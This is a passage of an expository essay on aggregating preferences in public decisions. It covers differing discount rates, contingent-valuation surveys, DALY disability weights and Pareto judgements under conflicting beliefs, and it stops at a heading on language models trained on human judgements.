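The simplest way to avoid inconsistency is to use one discount rate for everyone. If people had the same rate, a planner could average their utilities and remain consistent, but if their rates differ, she is overruling them. For example, a planner who applies 0.7 to Ann and Bob will refuse the change of +48, −140 and +100, though both want it. Some philosophers and economists would accept that, particularly those who follow Frank Ramsey in thinking it wrong to discount future well-being at all. But they would then be defending a view about what people ought to want rather than aggregating what they do want.

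A dictator satisfies both of Jackson and Yariv's conditions, and there are sensible ways to choose one, such as picking the person with the median discount factor. But the group's decisions would still give no weight to anyone else's patience or impatience, even if the population were split almost evenly between patient and impatient people.

One could also weaken unanimity. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, argue that unanimous agreement can be spurious when people reach it for conflicting reasons. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. The numbers below use equal weights.

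| | Ana | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility while the child is a baby | 1.96 | −1.9 | 0.03 |
| Utility once the child is an adult | −2 | 18 | 8 |
| Weight on the later period | 0.99 | 0.1 | |
| Total value of having the child | −0.02 | −0.1 | |

Ana and Bob are both against having a child, yet their average utility from having one is positive in both periods, so a household that used this average would want the child at any discount factor. They agree only because Ana cares about the period she dreads and Bob hardly cares about the period he would love. If they swapped discount factors, both would be in favour. Billot and Qu suggest that a planner should follow a unanimous preference only if it would remain unanimous after every such swap.

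With this weaker condition, a planner can average discount factors and utilities separately. However, she is guaranteed a single, constant discount factor only if the condition is weakened further, so that it applies just to plans that differ in the same two periods. The change to the park budget affects three years, so under this last condition the planner may ignore Ann and Bob's agreement about it. Yet their agreement is not spurious, because they value the money in the same way and would both still favour the change if their discount factors were swapped. Billot and Qu have a good reason to ignore Ann and Bob's agreement about the child, but that reason does not justify ignoring their agreement about the budget.

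A planner can also commit herself by taking the average once, choosing the best plan under weights of 1, 0.70, 0.53 and so on, and making that plan impossible to change. This respects unanimous preferences as they stood on the first day, but she cannot respond to anything that happens later.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a planner may not need such outside restraints. They separate three properties that writers often confuse. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, the trade-off between two dates depends only on the gap between them, not on how far off they are. They are time-invariant if they depend on how far dates are from the present, not on the calendar dates themselves, so that the planner in 2040 discounts 2041 just as the planner in 2030 discounted 2031. They are time-consistent if the planner's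 ranking of outcomes at fixed calendar dates never changes as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third.

Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" largely to mean stationarity. A planner who respects both Ann and Bob cannot have stationary preferences, but she can still keep to her plans if her preferences are tied to calendar dates. Each year, she has to multiply the weight she gives each person by that person's discount factor, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal, Ann has 64 per cent after one year and Bob has 36 per cent. Faced at that point with a choice between 10 immediately and 13.7 a year later, the planner values waiting at 10.4, so she waits, as originally planned.

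The drawback is that Bob's influence fades. He has 24 per cent of the weight after two years and 0.3 per cent after ten. Alcalá proves that in the long run all the weight goes to the most patient person. A defence of this is that Bob cared little about year ten when the planner made the plan, but when year ten arrives, he cares about that year's park as much as Ann does. Somebody born in year five never had a say in the plan. If the planner restores equal weights to be fair to them both, she becomes time-invariant again and starts to break her plans.

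Studying individuals does not easily settle which property a planner should keep, because someone who discounts exponentially is both time-consistent and time-invariant. Millner and Heal find time invariance problematic in many cases. In an earlier paper, *Collective intertemporal choice*, they show that a time-consistent utilitarian planner achieves the best possible result in managing a common resource or a public good, whereas a time-invariant one does not and can do worse than private property rights or voting. But they accept that time invariance seems more appealing for a society whose members keep changing, and time consistency for a project with a fixed set of users.

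### A government with a declining discount rate

Some governments use discount rates that fall over time, as the planner's did. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125. The rate keeps falling in steps and reaches 1 per cent after 300 years.

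Suppose that the government owns a forest that would yield benefits worth £100 million if felled in 40 years, or £190 million if felled in 60. Both dates fall in the band with a 3 per cent rate, and discounting at that rate over the 20 years between them makes the £190 million equivalent to £105 million at the earlier date. The government therefore plans to wait. Thirty years later, the two dates are 10 and 30 years away. If officials apply the same schedule from that day, the rate is 3.5 per cent and the £190 million is equivalent to only £95 million, so they fell the trees at the earlier date even though nothing but the date has changed.

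The schedule is not stationary, so the government has to choose between time invariance and time consistency. If it restarts the schedule at every appraisal, the schedule is time-invariant but produces the reversal. If it tied the schedule to the calendar, with 3 per cent for all years from 2053 until the next step down, it would preserve the plan. But officials would then apply different discount rates to two forests with the same prospects merely because they appraised one thirty years later.

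The Treasury builds its 3.5 per cent discount rate from 1.5 per cent for time preference and the risk of catastrophe, and 2 per cent for expected growth in consumption, since an extra pound is worth less to richer people. It lowers the rate for distant years because nobody knows what these figures will be, not because it is averaging the preferences of patient and impatient citizens. The mathematics is similar, though, because averaging over several possible discount rates gives the lowest ones more influence as the horizon lengthens, just as averaging over people gives more influence to the most patient.

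Uncertainty gives the government a better reason to change its mind than a mixture of tastes would. If growth is faster than expected, future citizens will be richer, so a higher discount rate makes sense, and felling the trees early may be the right response to new information. But thirty years of data should also narrow the range of plausible rates, so officials would have to work out a new schedule from what they had learned. If they apply the old schedule from a new starting date instead, the reversal is time-inconsistent.

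## Public valuations built from survey answers

The birds that nest in a public forest, unlike its timber, have no market price, so officials who compare a project's costs with its benefits often rely on surveys in which people say what such things are worth to them. Health researchers use another kind of survey to compare the harm done by blindness, depression and early death. Both methods average people's answers, which removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the errors that most people share.

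### From an average answer to a national value

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, such as cleaner water in a lake, and ask how much a household would pay for it in higher prices or taxes. They then multiply the average answer by the total population, according to the Cato Institute's *Misleading quantification*, which is critical of the method. If households would pay $50 on average and there are 100 million of them, the method values the cleaner water at $5 billion.

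US rules on compensation for pollution recognise the method. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* lists three well-known uses of it: air quality at the Grand Canyon, the operation of the Glen Canyon dam, and the damage from the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Much of the value at stake in such cases is "nonuse value", the value people place on things they will never visit or use. Nobody buys or sells it, so a survey is almost the only way to measure it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues asked a national sample of households what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003) reports the resulting estimates, which were in the billions of dollars.

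Exxon, which expected to face such an estimate in court, paid for research into the method's accuracy.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). In 1991 they gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. Each shopper read that migratory birds were dying in ponds of waste oil in another part of the country, and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. Shoppers then wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets each year, in higher prices. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether they put the number of birds dying each year at 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

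The researchers left out 29 per cent of the answers, mostly because they contained no figure or a zero that seemed to be a protest against the question. The last column of the table below shows what each bird would be worth if 100 million households gave the same average answer. It is only an illustration, since the researchers did not choose their shoppers to represent the nation.

| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean | Median | Implied value per bird |
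|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $4,000,000 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $390,000 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $44,000 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean answer by a tenth, so the value per bird fell by about 99 per cent. People may reasonably care less about each extra bird once many are safe, but it is hard to believe that the 2,000th bird matters greatly and the 3,000th hardly at all. *Contingent Valuation* illustrates the same problem with an example in which people might pay $25 to preserve water quality in one lake, $27 for ten lakes and $28 for two hundred.

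A planner who used these figures would make contradictory decisions. Suppose the nets cost $50,000 for each bird saved. A regional scheme that saves 2,000 birds costs $100 million and has a benefit of $8 billion, so it passes. A national scheme that saves 200,000 birds costs $10 billion and has a benefit of $8.8 billion, so it fails. Yet the national scheme might consist of a hundred regional ones, each of which would pass if officials assessed it alone.

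More respondents would not solve this. The $8 difference between the smallest and largest versions has a standard error of about $15, so it could easily be due to chance. The true difference might be as large as $37, but that is still far from a hundredfold increase. With a hundred times as many shoppers and the same means, the standard error would have fallen to about $1.50, but the average answers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds would still have been almost the same.

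The shoppers' reasoning is less clear. They may have pictured an oil-soaked bird and put a price on their distress, or paid for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Neither feeling depends much on the number of birds. In early discussion groups, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were estimating what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Anyone doing this would have good reason to give the same answer in every version, because the same nets could cover the same ponds. The researchers added a sentence to steer people away from costs, but it may not have worked on everyone.

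The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent" of the region's birds, "less than 1 percent", or "about 2 percent", so anyone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen a small loss in each case. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but planners who use real surveys face the same problem, because those surveys also have to describe large and unfamiliar quantities in some way, and the value depends on the description. A second experiment by the same team, about small oil spills and all oil spills, gave similar results.

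### Paying to keep and being paid to give up

A survey can ask how much people would pay for something or how much money they would accept to give it up. *Contingent Valuation* reports that the answers to these two questions differ by much more than economic theory can explain.

Suppose a council could close a footpath to build houses, and the houses would be worth £80 a year to each resident. Each resident would pay at most £30 a year to keep the path, but would want at least £150 a year to agree to lose it. The council should build the houses if it values the path at £30 a year per resident, but keep the path if it uses £150.

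The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would demand to give it up is not always a mistake. A person's income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. The economist Michael Hanemann showed that theory predicts a large gap when a thing has no close substitute, such as an endangered species. A fivefold gap is much harder to justify for a footpath when there is another in the next field, and it probably reflects a general tendency to mind losing things more than failing to gain them.

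In principle, the right question depends on who is entitled to the thing being valued. If the residents have a right to the path, the council should ask how much they would accept to give it up. Official advice has often favoured asking how much they would pay to keep it, because the answers are lower and steadier. Asking only one question keeps the contradiction out of the report, but it doesn't make the residents' preferences more consistent.

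### Whether better surveys remove the bias

In 1993 a panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose members included Kenneth Arrow, set standards for these surveys. It recommended asking people whether they would vote for a programme at a stated price, instead of asking them to name a figure. It also called for a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the same thing and researchers check whether the larger amount gets a higher value. The test became ordinary practice. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to analysing regulations, surveys should include scope tests both between groups and within one person's answers. The government replaced that version in 2023 but reinstated it in 2025.

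Scope tests expose some bad surveys, but passing one is weak evidence that a survey is good. The usual test is whether the value rises by more than chance would explain, not whether it rises by a sensible amount. With a hundred times as many shoppers, the difference between $80 and $88 would have been more than five standard errors, and the bird survey would have passed even though the shoppers were no more sensitive to the number of birds.

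Many researchers now show each person several options with different amounts and prices, and ask her to choose. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, points out in a 2010 foreword that shoppers in a real market can also compare alternatives, so the earlier experiments had set people an unusually hard task. He cites a study in which this format made answers more sensitive to scope, but also evidence that it may exaggerate what people would really pay by more than the older format does. Someone who sees 2,000 birds next to 200,000 will realise that she ought to offer more for the second. Her answers will then be in the right order, but she may have guessed the first figure and scaled it up to get the second.

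Voting questions have a similar problem. A substantial share of people still say yes when the price is very high, which inflates the average. According to Desvousges and colleagues, analysts now deal with this partly by cutting off the top of the distribution. This adjustment improves the estimate by lowering it, but respondents still say yes at implausible prices.

The method has a reasonable defence, since people answer fairly accurately when they know the product. In one set of experiments, hunters overstated what they would pay for deer permits by between nothing and a third, compared with real sales, and another study found no significant error for strawberries. A later review of 28 studies found a median overstatement of 35 per cent. If every value were 35 per cent too high, the ranking of projects by benefit would still be right, and a planner could correct the values by dividing them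 by 1.35. Insensitivity to scope is more harmful because it favours small projects over large ones. It also tends to affect goods that nobody buys, for which survey answers are hardest to check against real payments.

Abandoning the surveys would have a drawback too. A planner who leaves the birds out of the calculation in effect values them at zero, although most of the shoppers who gave a usable answer said they would pay something. The answers are decent evidence that people want the birds protected, but they are a poor guide to how much protection is worth buying.

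### Trading one group of lives against another

Health planners face a similar problem when they compare illnesses. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in the early 1990s with World Bank support, measures the harm from a disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. As *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, one DALY is a year of healthy life lost. A year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, called the disability weight, which ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If someone lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 and then dies five years early, the total is 2 + 5 = 7 DALYs.

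In the 1990s the researchers obtained the weights from small panels. According to *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, experts in Geneva agreed on weights for 22 conditions and then placed other conditions by comparing them with those 22. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* describes how 35 American volunteers later repeated the exercise in small groups.

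The panels answered two "person trade-off" questions about each condition. In the first, they could extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year or the lives of n₁ people with the condition by a year, and they had to say which n₁ made the two equally good. In the second, they compared a further year of life for 1,000 healthy people with curing n₂ people of the condition for a year. If w is the disability weight, the answers imply

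w = 1 − 1000/n₁ and w = 1000/n₂.

Many people would answer the first question with 1,000, because they think blind and sighted people have equally strong claims to another year of life. This implies a weight of 0. The same people might say that curing 5,000 people of blindness for a year is as good as extending 1,000 lives, which implies a weight of 0.2. The study's protocol required participants to revise conflicting answers until both implied the same weight.

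### Making the answers agree

*The value of DALY life* (Arnesen and Nord, 1999) gives the example of someone whose answers about blindness imply weights of 0 and 0.2, and who ends up with a weight of 0.09. She has to agree that extending the lives of 1,100 blind people is only as good as extending the lives of 1,000 sighted people, and that 11,000 cures are needed to match those 1,000 life-years, rather than the 5,000 she first gave. She cannot keep the answer that implied a weight of 0, because that weight would mean curing blindness has no value. Arnesen and Nord conclude that the protocol pushed people into devaluing the lives of the disabled, and that the resulting weights are artefacts of a forced compromise. The effect on actual weights could be large. The 1990s study gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, which implies that extending the lives of 2,500 blind people is equivalent to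 extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people.

Essink-Bot, Stouthard and colleagues (*The problems with disability weights*, 1999) replied that the weights describe how severe a condition is, not how much a disabled person's life is worth. Without the weights, they argued, preventing or curing a disability would count for nothing, which would itself discriminate against disabled people. They also complained that Arnesen and Nord had supported their case with a survey of only 11 people at a workshop, and had left out the workshop's organisers. Arnesen and Nord answered that they wanted to know what it was like to go through the exercise, so they had no reason to ask the people running it.

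The survey is limited evidence, but the main criticism does not depend on it. Essink-Bot and colleagues accept that the two questions need not give the same weight, because they are different questions. Someone can consistently believe that blindness makes life worse and that blind people have an equal claim to be kept alive. The protocol treated that pair of beliefs as an error and made the person give up part of each, so the rule created a fault that the individual did not have.

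Using only the question about cures would avoid this conflict, but the answers to that question can be inconsistent with one another. If treating one person in state A is as good as treating ten in state B, and treating one in state B is as good as treating ten in state C, then treating one in state A should be as good as treating a hundred in state C. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, tested this with master's students, who compared every pair among four chronic health states and a fatal one. None of the 39 students they included met even a minimum standard of consistency. Raising the number of people in the question from 10 to 100 did not make the answers more consistent, and neither did comparing states of similar severity.

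If a person who gave the first two answers said 30 instead of 100, C's weight relative to A would be one thirtieth when measured directly and one hundredth through B. The official figure would depend on which comparisons the researchers happened to use. The students may have shared a habit of giving moderate answers to extreme comparisons, but random errors would also stop the numbers from multiplying correctly. Schwarzinger and colleagues still consider the method promising because it captures people's views about how to share treatment fairly, which questions about a person's own health do not.

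*QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* proves that DALY models with weights from person trade-offs generally violate the Pareto principle, so a planner who uses them can choose an option that everyone considers worse. Suppose everyone would give up two years out of ten to avoid living with a condition, but its official weight is 0.09. Everyone then prefers nine healthy years to ten years with the condition, which they value at only eight healthy years. The planner values those ten years at 9.1 healthy years and chooses them instead.

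Discussion might improve people's answers before anyone forces them to agree. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* reports results from the European Disability Weights Project, a later study with its own panels. It found that discussion changed the trade-off numbers for severe depression and severe asthma a great deal, while the consistency checks that followed hardly changed them. Panel members may have corrected one another's misunderstandings or followed whoever spoke most confidently, and the final numbers would look the same either way.

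### From trade-offs to paired comparisons

By 1999 the study's leaders were proposing a new approach, and the 2010 edition replaced the panels with large surveys of the public. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and say which is healthier. They don't have to decide whose life to extend, which answers much of Arnesen and Nord's objection. *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* notes that since that edition the weights are supposed to measure only losses of health, not of well-being.

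The researchers convert the answers into scores by assuming that the more people agree on which of two people is healthier, the further apart the two conditions are. In the simplest version, the scores differ by half a unit if 69 per cent of people say the first person is healthier, and by a whole unit if 84 per cent do. But agreement is an imperfect measure of severity. Almost everyone would say a person with a slight limp is less healthy than someone without one, although the limp may do very little harm.

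The scores also need to be placed on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 2010 study went back to a simpler trade-off, between preventing deaths and preventing illnesses. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* found that in two studies of the general public, the answers to such questions were too poor to use. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which repeated the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, therefore also tested a statistical alternative. Recent editions of the Global Burden of Disease study still take their weights from the 2010 surveys and this European one.

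People largely agree on which conditions are worse, but agreement on the order does not determine the weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) surveyed 3,994 Dutch adults, whose answers ranked conditions in nearly the same order as the European study. But for 54 per cent of the conditions that both studies covered, the Dutch weight fell outside the European study's margin of error. Different groups of Dutch respondents gave very similar answers, which suggests that random error was small, but this would also happen if they all made the same misjudgements.

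Most respondents have never had the illnesses they compare, so they rely on a description of a sentence or two. If the description leaves out something important, nearly everyone will make the same mistake. The 2010 study gave complete hearing loss a weight of 0.033. The 2013 edition, which used a fuller description of the condition, raised it to 0.215. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, which had nearly 6,000 respondents and used only paired comparisons, put it at 0.669.

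Such differences affect budgets once officials put a price on a year of health. *The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* uses €50,000 to €100,000, in line with Dutch guidelines for cost–benefit analysis, and describes these figures as what society is willing to pay. At €50,000 per year of health, preventing complete hearing loss in 10,000 people would be worth about €17 million a year with the first weight, €108 million with the second and €335 million with the third.

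## Unanimous agreement based on false beliefs

The people who compared illnesses largely agreed on how to rank them, but they may have shared a mistake. People can also agree on an option because some of them are wrong about what it will do. The Pareto principle requires the planner to follow unanimous agreement about what to do even then, and welfare economists usually regard such agreement as the safest basis for a public decision.

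### The pillow bet

The economist David Kreps tells a story about two other economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet on what was inside a pillow. In the version that Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, analyse, Joe is 90 per cent sure that the filling is natural down and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is synthetic. Whoever is right gets $100 from the other. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, which destroys it, so they agree to share the $50 cost of a new one. Each man expects to gain

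0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55.

Both men want the bet and it leaves nobody else worse off, so it counts as an improvement under the Pareto principle. Yet the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and together they are certain to end up $50 poorer. Their expected gains add up to $110 because each man expects to win the same $100.

At least one of them must be badly wrong, since the chance of down cannot be both 90 and 10 per cent. If the true chance is 50 per cent, their errors offset each other and the average of their beliefs is right. But the Pareto principle uses only their preferences, which agree, and never combines the beliefs behind them.

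In the 2014 version of *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that the two men might enjoy betting enough to justify the cost of the pillow, which a planner could check by asking them. Enjoyment is a less convincing justification for trading in financial markets, where each side may expect to profit from the other and both pay fees. The 2012 version cites Barber and Odean's study of household brokerage accounts, in which trading costs left the most frequent traders with much worse returns.

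In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) explain why trades based on conflicting beliefs differ from ordinary ones. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob has the opposite taste, so she trades her banana for his apple. Ann and Bill, meanwhile, each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third. The same equations describe both trades, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas neither Alice nor Bob is mistaken in preferring a fruit.

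### Spurious unanimity

People can agree on an option for incompatible reasons, because their differences in belief offset their differences in taste. Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in 1997.

Suppose a council can keep a bus service or replace it with a tram. A survey of the ground will determine whether the tram runs through the north or the south of the town. Ruth lives in the north and Sam in the south, and each values a tram near home at 1, a tram on the other side of town at 0, and the bus at 0.8. The numbers are adapted from an example in Brandl (2020), *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*.

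| | Ruth | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of the northern route | 90% | 10% | |
| Expected value of the tram | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Value of the bus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Actual value if the tram runs north | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual value if the tram runs south | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ruth and Sam both vote for the tram because they want opposite routes and each expects to get their own. If both put the chance of the northern route between 20 and 80 per cent, they would both vote for the bus. Similarly, the couple in Billot and Qu's example agreed not to have a child only because they discounted the future differently.

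This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. A planner who added up Ruth's and Sam's own expectations would value the tram at 1.8, but it is worth 1 whichever way it runs, so no belief about the route could justify that figure. Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. If society and its members all maximise expected utility, each with their own beliefs, society can satisfy the Pareto principle only by copying one person's preferences, unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utility function.

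### Four repairs

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose that the planner evaluate each option under every reasonable belief, using the same belief for everyone each time. They count a belief as reasonable if one of the people involved holds it or if it is a weighted average of their beliefs. An option is "belief-neutral" inferior if it does worse than an alternative under every reasonable belief. The bet loses $50 in total under Joe's belief, Bob's belief or any weighted average of the two, so a planner who gives the two men equal weight should prefer no bet.

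This version depends on the equal weights. If the planner cared more than twice as much about Joe's money as about Bob's, she would judge the bet worthwhile under Joe's belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a second version that works for any weights. Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an expected $80 from Bob to Joe. If Bob instead gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow intact, each man would be $25 better off than with the bet. A suitable payment exists for every other reasonable belief too, so the bet is wasteful under all of them.

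Gilboa and colleagues make a smaller change to the Pareto principle. Under their "no-betting" version, an option is an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it if they all held some single shared belief. The bet fails this test because Joe gains only if the chance of down is above 62.5 per cent, and Bob only if it is below 37.5 per cent. But this version gives the planner no reason to forbid the bet either, because both men still want it.

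The no-betting test allows some useful deals between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She is 90 per cent sure of success but unwilling to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30 per cent, yet he will provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal passes the test because it would still suit them both if Barry shared Agnes's optimism. Unlike the pillow bet, which creates a new risk, the deal moves an existing risk to someone who can bear it.

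In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2014), Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues suggest a stricter test that requires each person to prefer the option under every person's belief. Joe would have to want the bet even if he held Bob's belief, under which he would expect to lose $105. By contrast, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who do not assign precise probabilities.

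A planner can also average beliefs and add up tastes separately. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limited the Pareto principle to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on, and showed that society must then use weighted combinations of people's beliefs and of their utilities. Brandl adds conditions that fix the weights. Under these conditions, the planner takes the plain average of the beliefs, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds up the utilities. Down and synthetic filling are equally likely under the average belief, so Joe and Bob would lose $25 each on average. The planner therefore rejects the bet however she weighs one man's money against the other's.

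In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted, as she might when experts disagree about the future effects of AI. He proves that, under his first set of conditions, a utilitarian planner of this kind adopts one person's belief rather than any average of people's beliefs. An average that guarded against error would need different weights for each policy, which would make it very sensitive to the policies' outcomes. In the pillow example, the bet loses $50 whichever person's belief she adopts, if she applies it to both men and weights them equally.

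Averaging applies again if people have different tastes, at least some of them have a belief in common, and each person's range of plausible beliefs has a suitable shape around a central estimate. The planner then defers to people's confidence by giving more weight to those with narrower ranges. This could give the most biased people the most influence, because overconfidence is the bias that Brunnermeier and colleagues suspect in Joe and Bob.

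### A poisonous pillow

The repairs differ more when opening the pillow might do some good. In a variant based on an example from Brunnermeier and colleagues, Bob is 90 per cent sure that the pillow is poisonous and Joe is 90 per cent sure that it is harmless. If it is harmless, Joe wins the $100 and they share the cost of a new pillow as before. If it is poisonous, Bob wins the $100 and also gets a further $100 of benefit from getting rid of it. Together, they now lose $50 if the pillow is harmless and gain $100 if it is poisonous.

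| Rule | Original bet | Poisonous pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | Accept | Accept |
| Belief-neutral criterion, equal weights | Reject | No ranking |
| No-betting Pareto principle | No ranking | Accept |
| Average beliefs, equal weights | Reject | Accept |
| One person's belief, equal weights | Reject | Depends on whose |

The bet is worth a total of −$35 on Joe's belief and +$85 on Bob's, so the belief-neutral criterion cannot rank it. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. The bet is worth $25 on the average belief. It passes the no-betting test because each man would gain $5 if they both put the chance of poison at 40 per cent, although neither man's belief is close to that figure.

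Gilboa and colleagues defend the use of beliefs that nobody holds. If each person may be wrong, they argue, we can hardly rule out that everyone is. A regulator can also apply their test without knowing what people believe, as long as she knows how each outcome would affect them. But a shared belief that makes a deal look good is no evidence that the deal is good. Averaging people's beliefs is open to a similar objection. If Bob has tested the pillow and Joe is guessing, a planner who averages their beliefs discards most of what Bob has learned.

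### Mistakes that everyone shares

All these repairs rely on disagreement. Suppose that Joe and Bob are both 90 per cent sure that someone has hidden $500 in a pillow, but the pillow is empty. Cutting it open costs $50, so they expect a joint gain of 0.9 × 500 − 50 = $400 and will lose $50. The set of reasonable beliefs contains only their false one, so the plan passes under the belief-neutral criterion, the no-betting test and the average. A planner who feared distorted beliefs might be more cautious, but she would still start from the same false belief.

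Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can miss mistakes that everyone makes, but they have a way to catch one kind. Suppose all motorists know that 1 in 100 of them will have an accident this year, but each thinks her own chance is 1 in 1,000. A seat belt prevents $1,000 of harm in an accident and causes $5 worth of discomfort. Each motorist expects a benefit of only $1, so she doesn't wear one. These beliefs cannot all be true, because they contradict the accident rate that everyone accepts. If the planner considers only beliefs that fit that rate, the average benefit is $10, and a seat-belt law is better than no law.

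This method would not help if people were also wrong about the overall rate. That limit matters for the crisis that prompted the paper's 2012 version, in which Brunnermeier and colleagues write that most investors had thought it unrealistic for house prices to fall by more than 20 per cent. Where some investors were more pessimistic, the criterion could compare the two views and perhaps detect a wasteful bet between them. It would have detected no problem if everyone was equally optimistic.

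### When people regard each other's preferences as wrong

So far the planner has corrected people's beliefs. *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (Segal and Zhou, 2026) instead lets the members of society correct one another. People may regard someone's preferences as wrong because they harm that person or others, waste resources, or are immoral, and may not want society to count those preferences unchanged.

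Joe and Bob already disagree in this way. Each thinks that the bet is good for himself and that the other is mistaken to want it.

| | Joe's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Joe's view | $55 | −$105 | −$50 |
| In Bob's view | −$105 | $55 | −$50 |
| Average of the two views | −$25 | −$25 | −$50 |

Segal and Zhou consider two orders in which a society could combine such views. If it starts with the rows, each person combines everyone's corrected preferences into a view of what society should do, and society then combines those views. If it starts with the columns, society combines all the opinions about what is good for Joe, does the same for Bob, and then weighs the two men's interests against each other.

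Addition and averaging give the same answer in either order, but other rules may not. Suppose that the only alternative to the bet is a charge of $40 each, and that the planner averages opinions but judges each option by whoever does worst. If she works along the rows, in each man's view whoever does worst loses $105 from the bet and $40 from the charge, so she chooses the charge. If she works down the columns, each man's averaged loss from the bet is $25, which is less than the charge, so she chooses the bet.

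Segal and Zhou prove that if the two orders are to produce the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities. If uᵢⱼ is person j's utility as corrected by person i, we can write such a rule as

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ(uᵢⱼ).

The functions let the planner, for example, make large losses count for more than their dollar value, as long as she does so before adding. This is close to what a utilitarian does, but she doesn't have to assume that people's own preferences are correct.

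The result does not determine whose corrections deserve weight. In a village of ten, nine people might think the tenth is wrong to keep a religious fast. If the planner weights all ten opinions equally, the tenth villager's own view of what is good for her counts for a tenth of the total. Segal and Zhou leave room for tolerance, since people can regard a preference as wrong and still think society should accept it. Whether the planner respects the villager's preference then depends on how many of her neighbours are tolerant in this way.

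### Who decides what is wrong

Most of the repairs allow the planner to overrule beliefs but not tastes. People's choices alone do not show whether beliefs or tastes explain them. Suppose the planner thinks down and synthetic filling are equally likely. Joe would make the same bet if he were 90 per cent sure the filling was down, or if he agreed with the planner about the odds but a dollar were worth nine times as much to him if the filling was down. The second explanation is absurd for a pillow, but it is plausible for insurance, which someone may buy because she would need the money more after a fire.

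A planner therefore needs other evidence that a belief is distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of people who invest heavily in their own employer or in companies close to their line of work. Spreading risk doesn't explain these investments, because the shares tend to do badly when the investors' jobs are in danger. Better information doesn't seem to explain them either, since the investors lose money on average. Overconfidence is a reasonable remaining explanation.

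Evidence of this kind is easier to find for repeated choices than for single ones. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their criterion has no use where science can measure a probability, since people could be told the answer. But they see no comparable way to determine the chance of a war breaking out in the Middle East next year. Some economists hold that rational people can start from different beliefs because they have different backgrounds. On that view, a planner cannot infer from two people's disagreement that either has reasoned badly, although at most one of two conflicting probabilities can be accurate.

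Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, but limit it to conflicts between people. If a single investor puts most of her savings into one company, they do not let the planner overrule her merely because an observer is less optimistic. This restraint is sensible because the planner's own beliefs may be no better. Mudekereza cites experimental evidence that policy professionals also have biased beliefs. The case for overruling Joe and Bob is unusually strong because the planner does not need to know what is in the pillow.

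Giving people full information would correct a mistake that everyone shares, but somebody has to have the information first. A regulator who wanted to restrain mortgage lending while all investors were optimistic would have had to trust her own forecast of house prices over theirs.

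## Language models and news feeds trained on human judgements

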